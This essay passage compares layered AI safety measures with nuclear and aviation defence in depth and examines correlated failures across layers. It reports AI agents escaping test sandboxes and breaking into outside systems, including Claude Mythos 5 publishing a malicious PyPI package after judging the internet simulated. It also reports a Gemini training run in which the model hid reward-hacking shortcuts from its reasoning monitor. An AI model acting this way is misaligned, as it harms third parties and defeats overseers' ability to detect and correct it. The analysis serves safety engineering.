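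Once a model is in use, filters check requests and answers. A classifier, usually a smaller model, estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the text if the score is too high. These filters most closely match Level 3, the automatic systems that take over when prevention has failed. They share that level's main limitation, since engineers build them for the kinds of harm they have thought of, much as reactor designers prepare for design-basis accidents.

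Monitoring looks for signs of trouble over a longer period, as Level 2 does in a reactor. This has become harder as models have begun to work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might read a file, create a password and open a connection to another computer. Each step could be permissible on its own, but together they could copy confidential data out of the company. OpenAI writes in an account of such long tasks that monitors have to assess what a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

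The company learned this from its own incidents. It then stopped using a new model internally and rebuilt its safety system around defence in depth and monitoring whole sequences. It also turned the failures into tests, and found that a model that did better on them behaved more safely in real use. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems.

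Model security keeps outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can run. It also includes sandboxes, closed test environments meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. Weight protection and sandboxes both work like a containment building, which serves Levels 3 and 4. Developers can limit how many people can access the weights, but they then have to build new tools so that researchers can still do their jobs.

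The last layer is incident response. Inside the company, this means stopping a training run, withdrawing a model or blocking an account, which corresponds to Level 4, accident management. OpenAI has published a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports. Level 5, protecting people outside the company, depends mostly on others.

### One accident at a time

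The five nuclear levels follow a single accident as it gets worse, whereas the AI layers guard against several different accidents, so counting them together exaggerates the protection against any one. Chemical engineers avoid this mistake in layer of protection analysis by assessing one scenario at a time. The table does the same for three scenarios, based on rough judgement.

| Layer | Nearest nuclear level | A customer wants help with an attack | A thief has copied the model | An agent breaks out during training |
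|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | 1 | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| Training for safe behaviour | 1 | Helps | Thief can train it away | May be unfinished |
| Testing before release | 1 | Helps | No help | Comes too late |
| Filters | 3 | Help | No help | Little help |
| Monitoring | 2 | Helps | No help | Helps |
| Security of the model | 3 and 4 | Little help | Has already failed | Helps |
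| Incident response | 4 and 5 | Helps | Little help | Helps |

OpenAI's condition that every defence would have to fail is nearly true only for the customer. A thief who defeats one layer faces hardly any of the others. For the agent, protection depends almost entirely on the sandbox, the monitoring and how quickly somebody responds.

Three of the seven layers are at Level 1. The IAEA also puts prevention first, but it does not accept good prevention as an excuse for weak later levels. In AI the later levels are thin, especially for models still inside the company. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of an essay by the former OpenAI employee David Robinson, monitoring at OpenAI once raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. The IAEA prefers automatic first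 steps to prevent such delays.

Level 4 has a further gap, because nobody can recall a model after someone steals it or its developer publishes the weights. Reactor staff can keep cooling a damaged core for weeks, but a developer cannot control a stolen copy of its model.

OpenAI's 2025 statement contains no Level 5 plan for warning or protecting the public. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* discusses public protection using the history of fire, which led cities to adopt hydrants, fire brigades and building codes, and of electricity, which led to insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing laboratories. The foundation offers this history as encouragement, but by its own account cities burned and people were electrocuted before those layers existed.

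Some outer layers of protection for AI already exist. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which may stop an attacker even if every layer at the AI company has failed. Shah and colleagues also want to use AI to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. There is still little evidence of how well such measures would work against AI risks.

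### Robinson's case for nuclear-style care

Robinson helped build the system he criticised. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He explained his resignation in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

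Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. OpenAI regards this practice as a strength. Its 2025 statement argued that AI improves gradually, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson replied that such an approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems' capabilities.

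His recent examples came from OpenAI, whose agents got out of a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its protections, but they soon failed again. Robinson blamed "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

*Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes the former employee's call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" at AI laboratories, so that an ordinary human mistake could not lead to disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. According to 华尔街见闻, he recommended that companies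 borrow much more from industries with that experience and that, before building significantly more powerful systems, they develop a science that ensures models choose safely when nobody is watching.

OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. There is evidence for the claim about pausing, since besides shelving the Astra launch, OpenAI had interrupted Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. A reactor operator that found a layer missing would do much the same, but rules enforced by someone else would require it to stop, whereas OpenAI decided for itself.

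Robinson's argument is weakest where it contrasts aviation with trial and error. Aviation owes much of its safety to trial and error, from the Comet crashes onwards. Redundancy made this tolerable by keeping most failures small. Even the worst accident destroyed only an aircraft or two, and the industry carried on and learned from it.

Robinson's argument is therefore strongest for failures that might be too large to learn from. He quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, warning that the rapid acceleration of AI could very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If Christiano is right, OpenAI can keep learning from failures only as long as its layers of protection keep them small.

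### Three objections to the comparison

Some sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that nuclear power and aviation offer many lessons for making it safer. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that best practices from the safety engineering of aircraft, bridges and nuclear plants are difficult to transfer to general-purpose AI.

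The comparison is difficult partly because AI has no agreed theory of how models fail. Nuclear engineers know how much heat a core gives off after shutdown and at what temperature its cladding reacts with steam, so they can work out how long they have before the fuel melts and how much water would prevent it. Nobody can make similar calculations for deception by a language model. Robinson himself complained that the industry had not even defined alignment, let alone achieved it. Without such a theory, a developer cannot be sure that a new layer would protect the public from the hazard.

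Defenders of the comparison can reply that American officials first required containment buildings because they could not calculate the risk. This is a good answer to anyone who wants reliable failure rates before adding protections, but it is less convincing about where to put them. Libby at least knew that the danger was radioactive material and that a strong building would hold much of it back. AI developers are often unsure how a failure would happen, as well as how often. Robinson concedes this by calling for new science, so his two recommendations have to go together.

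Another objection is that AI changes too fast to have the design stability that Downer credits for airliners' reliability. Robinson worked on 12 launches in three and a half years, so there was at least one every three and a half months on average. Fixed rules might soon require protections against outdated problems. OpenAI gives this as a reason for building revision into its Preparedness Framework, so that the framework does not "ossify" around obsolete methods.

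One advantage of speed is that a developer can correct a model for all its users in a day, while an airline may need years to modify a fleet. But quick corrections don't replace a long operating record. If the next model differs in ways nobody understands, its developer has to show again that the old safeguards work. Rules can also allow for technology that varies, as Part 53 does for reactors. A similar rule for AI would let a company replace a layer with a better one, but would not let it keep revising its policy until only one layer was left.

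The third objection is that industrial equipment fails without intent, whereas a hostile user may spend weeks trying to get past a filter, and a misaligned model might try to deceive its monitor. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect standard safety engineering to work well against honest mistakes by AI, as it does against human ones, but they treat misuse and misalignment as contests with an adversary. They hesitate to use a monitor's findings to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

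This is the most serious of the three objections, but it weakens only part of the comparison. Nuclear plants also have guards, and Sagan warned that an extra guard could turn out to be a traitor. For the second line of defence, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an "untrusted insider", an employee who might be working for the other side, giving it only the access it needs and checking what it does. So the people who protect a plant from sabotage may have more to teach AI developers than the engineers who choose its pumps, at least about models that resist control. The careful planning and backup that Robinson wants apply to both security and engineering.

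### A system smarter than its makers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that layered protection will fail against a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. They also compare AI with nuclear power, but as a warning. At Chernobyl, a reaction ran out of control faster than people could respond, even though the designers understood the reactor's physics far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

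They object that an intelligent adversary can search for a way through a stack of imperfect measures, rather than relying on chance. Three independent layers that each fail one time in ten let through one random fault in a thousand, as in the house fire. An adversary that can try a thousand separate routes, each with the same one-in-a-thousand odds, has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. More layers of the same quality would lower that figure, but a more capable adversary could try more routes or think of one the designers had missed.

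The usual reply is that failed attempts can reveal the adversary. If each failed attempt has a 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and any alarm leads someone to shut the system down at once, the adversary's chance of escaping falls to about 1 per cent, however many routes it tries. On this view, imperfect layers are valuable because they provide time and evidence, as long as somebody acts on the alarm. A delay of two and a half hours would remove much of the benefit.

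Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system smarter than its makers might not need to try anything visible. It could work out a way past the layers in advance and behave well until it was confident of success. Its makers would have tested the layers only on weaker systems, and the first real test would come from a system that must not defeat them even once. Engineers in other industries have rarely had to get such protections right the first time.

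Shah and colleagues do not claim to refute this in Google DeepMind's plan. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work, and say their approach need not withstand an arbitrarily capable system. Like OpenAI, they rely instead on AI improving without large jumps. Developers could then test each generation while it is only slightly more capable than the last, correct the safeguards, and use AI systems to help supervise their successors.

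The disagreement is thus largely about whether what developers learn from one generation of AI systems still holds for the next. The plan assumes that capabilities will grow smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort, but not that they will grow smoothly over time, and it acknowledges that this creates a difficulty. If AI begins to speed up its own development, several small steps could follow one another within weeks, but people would still need time to investigate an incident, agree on its cause and rebuild a safeguard, however small the step that produced it.

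The incidents of 2026 involved systems that people could still detect and stop. They show that existing layers can fail against agents much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so developers would be unwise to rely on the same layers against stronger ones. They do not show that better layers must fail. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it is like a bursting reactor vessel, a failure that no later level could be relied on to contain. A developer would then need far stronger evidence that its training had worked than anyone can now offer, or would have to not build it, as Perrow advised for nuclear power.

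## Do the layers fail independently?

The estimate that one random fault in a thousand gets past three imperfect layers assumes that the layers fail independently. Nearly every other calculation of the value of layers assumes this too. Chemical engineers count only independent layers, and aircraft engineers multiply the failure rates of separate channels. OpenAI's condition that all its defences would have to fail is reassuring only if no single cause can defeat several of them.

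The positions differ on whether engineers can find and remove most of the links between layers. If they can, several moderately good layers are the cheapest way to make a system very safe. If many links stay hidden, an extra layer adds much less safety than calculated, and the money might be better spent on removing the hazard. People can also create these links, as when Sagan's guards watch less carefully because others are watching too.

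### A candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing gaps where electrical cables passed through a wall. They used a candle to look for draughts, and the flame ignited the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety.

The plant had several emergency pumps and valves that could cool each reactor. But their power and control cables ran close together, and Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept the core covered and undamaged with other pumps, including a small one that normally served the control rods. Nobody had counted it as emergency cooling, but it was on a different circuit and still worked.

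An analyst who looked only at the pumps would have counted several layers and missed that their cables made them closer to a single layer. In 1980 the NRC required plants to protect at least one set of shutdown equipment from any single fire. One accepted method was a wall that could resist fire for three hours. Another was a 20-foot gap with nothing combustible in it, together with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers.

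### Three engines without oil seals

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 had three engines of the same type. It left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. Overnight, as a safety check, mechanics had replaced a small magnetic detector in each engine's oil system that collects metal particles, a sign of wear. The mechanics were used to receiving detectors with rubber seals already fitted, and nobody noticed that these had none. Oil leaked from all three engines.

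The crew shut down the tail engine when its oil pressure fell, and turned back. When the gauges showed the other two engines losing oil as well, the crew suspected the gauges, because three such failures at once seemed almost impossible. If each engine fails independently on one flight in 10,000, all three would fail on the same flight once in a trillion flights. Both wing engines then stopped, and the airliner descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the tail engine. They had shut it down early enough to save it, and they landed safely at Miami.

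The engines had separate oil supplies, and no fault in one could have spread to the others, but they had all been maintained on the same night. For long flights by twin-engined aircraft, American rules now restrict doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. An airline that has to do so must use different mechanics or have a second qualified person supervise.

### The flood at Fukushima

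An earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner had most recently estimated the highest likely wave at about 6 metres.

The water disabled the seawater cooling pumps and all but one of the working diesel generators. At Units 1 and 2 it also flooded the batteries. This knocked out most of Level 3 of the nuclear scheme, the automatic emergency systems. The same flood hampered Level 4, accident management, because operators had to work in the dark with few instruments and could not open some valves from the control room. Level 5, the emergency response outside the plant, was also affected. The centre that was supposed to coordinate it had lost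 power and communications, and its staff eventually abandoned it. Three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

The plant did have some diversity. Most of its diesel generators needed seawater for cooling, but three newer ones used air. Two of these stood above the water and were undamaged, but they couldn't supply power because the electrical panels that distributed it were in a flooded basement. The third, at Unit 6, still had working panels and fuel, and operators used it to cool Units 5 and 6, where no fuel melted.

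Fukushima is strong evidence that diversity helps and that one overlooked connection can easily cancel the benefit. People remember the accidents in which layers failed together, so these three do not show how often that happens. Most engine failures affect only one engine, and most broken pumps have a working backup. Engineers need a model and records of such ordinary failures to estimate how often layers fail together.

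### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure, which the reactor-risk analyst Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, divides a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every similar channel at once. The shared fraction is called beta (β). If each channel fails with probability Q when called on, the chance that two channels both fail is approximately:

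P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that both channels fail separately. Suppose each channel fails once in a hundred demands. If no failures are shared, both channels fail together once in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of failures are shared, the calculation becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

Total failure therefore happens about once in 900 demands. Even though only a modest fraction of failures are shared, this is almost eleven times as often as if the layers failed independently. Shared failures account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

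| Arrangement | Share of failures in common | All channels fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing once in 100 demands | None | 10,000 demands |
| The same two channels | 10 per cent | 900 demands |
| Three such channels | 10 per cent | 1,000 demands |
| Two such channels, better separated | 1 per cent | 5,000 demands |
| Two channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands | 10 per cent | 10,000 demands |

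A third channel reduces the risk very little, although it would reduce it a hundredfold if all failures were independent. Reducing the shared fraction helps far more. The last row's figure depends on better channels having fewer shared failures as well as fewer separate ones. If a manufacturer eliminates only the separate ones, all the channels still fail together about once in 1,000 demands.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. It therefore undervalues the third channel when some causes would disable only two. More elaborate models count these cases separately, but they need more data. Engineers often choose a beta of between 1 and 10 per cent from general tables or a scoring sheet. These figures come mostly from similar pieces of equipment, so they are of little use for layers as different as a software filter and a human reviewer.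 They also don't identify specific shared weaknesses, such as the panels in the basement at Fukushima, which can be found only by tracing the connections.

### Twenty-seven programs

Two copies of a program contain the same errors, so they fail together. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the majority will usually be right.

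John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment they published in 1986. They gave 27 students at two American universities a specification for a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and did not discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

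Most of the programs were very reliable, and some never failed. But in 1,255 of the million cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight of the 27 failed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that later work by the team that ran the experiment traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations. The students had not copied one another but had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

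Avizienis and other supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed the disciplined process of a real project and that the acceptance tests were too weak. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the failures were independent, and had never denied that several versions could improve reliability. The critics had a reasonable point about the size of the effect, since professional teams and tougher tests might have removed many of the shared errors. But the remaining errors could still have been related, so anyone who multiplied the failure rates would have needed evidence that they were not. Ron and colleagues recount that Les Hatton later argued that using several versions could be worthwhile even when their failures are correlated.

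Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in theory why separate teams make the same mistakes. Their explanation, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends to AI, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The chance that two layers both miss a problem is:

P(both miss) = average miss rate of the first × average miss rate of the second + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two layers tend to find the same cases difficult. Suppose nine-tenths of cases are easy, and each layer misses 5 per cent of those, while the remaining tenth are hard, and each layer misses 55 per cent of those. Each layer then misses 10 per cent of cases overall, so independence would suggest that both miss 1 per cent. The true figure is:

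0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0325

That is more than three times as many, even though neither layer affects the other. By the same formula, if the layers work so differently that the cases hard for one are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and they fail together less often than independent layers would. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that deliberately choosing different methods could, in principle, achieve this.

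### The same test with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification, the 200 acceptance tests and a million random cases. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests.

Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Using different vendors and languages did not prevent this. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

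Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two sound programs could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. The results are close to what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs shared the same 419 errors. About 31 per cent of groups of three would then include at least two of those 18, and about 32 per cent of the actual groups failed at least once. Voting therefore removed most of the errors unique to one program but left the widely shared ones.

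None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using Codex alone would have worked better than voting, if anyone had known in advance to choose it. The experiment also used only one specification, and a few of the failures came from an ambiguity in it. A larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, which Ghanem summarises, covered 224 programming problems and 12 models. In that study, a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently.

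### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many safety layers for AI are language models. A developer may use one model to write code, a second to review it and a third to watch for bad behaviour. Measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes are therefore useful, even when they come from tasks unrelated to safety.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting models as similar merely because both answer correctly. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The study found substantial correlation, and more of it between models that shared a developer or a basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so a developer who uses the best available model at every layer may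 end up with the least diverse layers. However, some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models can pick the same one without having inherited a flaw from the same source.

Different models' errors were also correlated in a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model estimated the probabilities of events in 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made little difference. The study cites correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, from earlier research that used different questions.

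When errors are this highly correlated, a second or third opinion adds little. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the average squared error due to random variation by about 15 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of people, the reduction would be about 53 per cent.

The highest agreement comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which reports that models answering a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. Correlated errors partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, but some of the 15 models were much weaker than the best, and they probably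 lowered the majority's accuracy too.

Given these studies, we can't safely assume that two models are independent just because they come from different companies. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models. But the studies measured knowledge and judgement on particular questions, such as those about Colombian law. A monitor that looks for stolen passwords might have quite different blind spots from the agent it watches, and these studies can't show whether it does.

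For some hazards, ordinary software tools can provide a more independent check. A program that checks whether code misuses memory is not trained on the model's training text, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the model. Ghanem prefers such tools wherever they exist, but points out that they can only check code against a stated requirement. If that requirement is wrong, every layer that relies on it will pass the same dangerous result.

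### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Such measurements can only be made on layers that already exist. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai considered seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They judged in advance whether each technique would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions.

The first two techniques train a model on ratings of its answers, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from another AI. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In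 iterated amplification, people divide hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and train a new system on the combined results.

"Yes" in the table means that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Too costly to use | Very high or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Training carries over badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
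| Human ratings | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI ratings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

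Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do one bad thing, such as write insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. The last column covers a model that behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

The three techniques that are easy to add to present methods share five weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than three layers that failed independently. All the techniques except Scientist AI depend on training carrying over well to new situations. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since that dependence is the only weakness they clearly share. It is uncertain whether developers can combine them, because nobody has shown debate working in the training of a leading model.

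Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same ways as other techniques. Suppose a first layer misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If a second layer misses only 5 per cent, but the first misses all of those too, 5 per cent of dangerous cases get past both layers. If the second layer instead misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, only 2 per cent get past both.

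The table is a set of informed guesses. The paper calls its analysis exploratory, and its text does not always match the table. For example, the text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so it could stand for a chance of 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Two techniques can also share a vulnerability without failing on the same occasion. High cost differs from the other problems in the table because it leads developers to leave a layer out. The table also excludes monitoring, testing and restrictions on access, which may be the layers least like the ones it compares.

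### One false assumption at Anthropic

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open. All the tests came from the same outside partner.

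Several protections depended on the belief that the tests were isolated. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), acknowledged that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look, because it supposedly couldn't reach any real systems. Claude's training to avoid harm was still in place, but the instructions gave it a reason to treat real computers as simulated. Under layer of protection analysis, these layers were not independent, because one wrong setting could defeat them all.

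In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to put a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. Early on, it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the site was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. It published the package, which 15 real systems installed, and used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

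Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real. The false assumption would have passed from the instructions to the model, and then to the layer meant to check the model. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour, and its filters for hacking requests would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth.

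The open connection only partly explains the incidents. The false instructions also exposed a weakness in the layer of good behaviour. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but now thinks the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

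Some protection came from outside Anthropic, when PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour. That system had no information about what Anthropic had told Claude, so it could not share the mistake. Anthropic's search for further incidents was less independent, because Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records that an automated scan had flagged out of about 481 million. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that it worked. METR, an outside organisation, is carrying out its own investigation.

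### A penalty that hid the evidence

One layer can also damage another directly. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but training can make that reasoning unreliable as evidence, as Shah and colleagues warned.

Google reported an example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for "reward hacking" (earning a high score through a shortcut that does not really do the task) had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The proportion of shortcuts it took without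 mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the signs are a fair measure of the shortcuts, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 were silent. By the end there would have been 1,260, of which about 459 were silent. Anyone judging the training by the model's reasoning would have seen a great improvement.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty likely caused the change. But this was one small run, and other models might respond differently. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, developers give up a convenient way to correct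 bad intentions when they see them. Chemical engineers make the same choice when they refuse to let an alarm share a sensor with the controls.

### What to measure

Independence is easier to test for AI than for reactors, because nobody has to wait for an accident. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests and recorded misdeeds, test every layer on all of them, and note which cases each layer misses. Normal use doesn't provide this information, because a request blocked by one filter never reaches the later layers.

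A developer can detect dependence between two layers with a few hundred cases, by testing the second layer on cases that have already got past the first. If each layer misses one case in a hundred and they are independent, both miss the same case once in 10,000, so a random sample would have to be very large to reveal dependence. The developer can instead give the second layer 300 cases that the first missed. The second should miss about three of them if the layers are independent, and about 32 if a tenth of their failures are shared.

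Ghanem proposes a similar measure for a model that checks another model's work. It is the checker's miss rate on the other model's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on mistakes planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the checker misses 20 per cent of the model's mistakes but only 5 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and the check is much less useful than its general record suggests. The planted mistakes have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the ratio will mostly reflect the difference in difficulty.

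Neither test would have revealed the open connection at Anthropic, because the layers there failed through a shared belief. A developer could look for shared beliefs, much as one would trace the cables at Browns Ferry, by deliberately introducing one false assumption at a time into a closed copy of the system. For example, it could tell the model, the monitor and the staff that a test is isolated when it is not, and see which of them notice.

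A good result would apply only to the kinds of case and the models tested, so Ghanem wants developers to repeat the measurement whenever they update a model. He also notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and test the same software fail together across all three jobs. Until developers publish such measurements for their own layers, outsiders have little reason to multiply the layers' failure rates.

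## Can a layer's strength be shown before it is needed?

Even when two layers are independent, nobody can multiply their failure rates without knowing them. A smoke alarm's failure rate is fairly easy to measure because there are thousands of house fires a year. It is much harder to measure the rate for a layer that may have to work only once in a century. Rationalists need these rates because they calculate risk to decide how much protection to add. Downer thinks that nobody can predict extremely low failure rates, and that only long service with a stable design can establish them. Structuralists also distrust such figures, and this uncertainty is why they require several layers.

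### A billion hours without failure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much one can learn from watching a program run perfectly. They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about what the rate is. If the program has run for a time T without failing, then:

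P(no failure for a further time t) = T ÷ (T + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is roughly one per billion hours. To have an even chance of getting through the next billion hours without failing, the program must already have run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

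An observer with other grounds for confidence can start from a stronger belief, but the conclusion then comes mostly from that belief rather than from the test. In one of their examples, a tester wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli came to the same conclusion by asking how long it would take to see a single failure in a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion.

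| Copies on test at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

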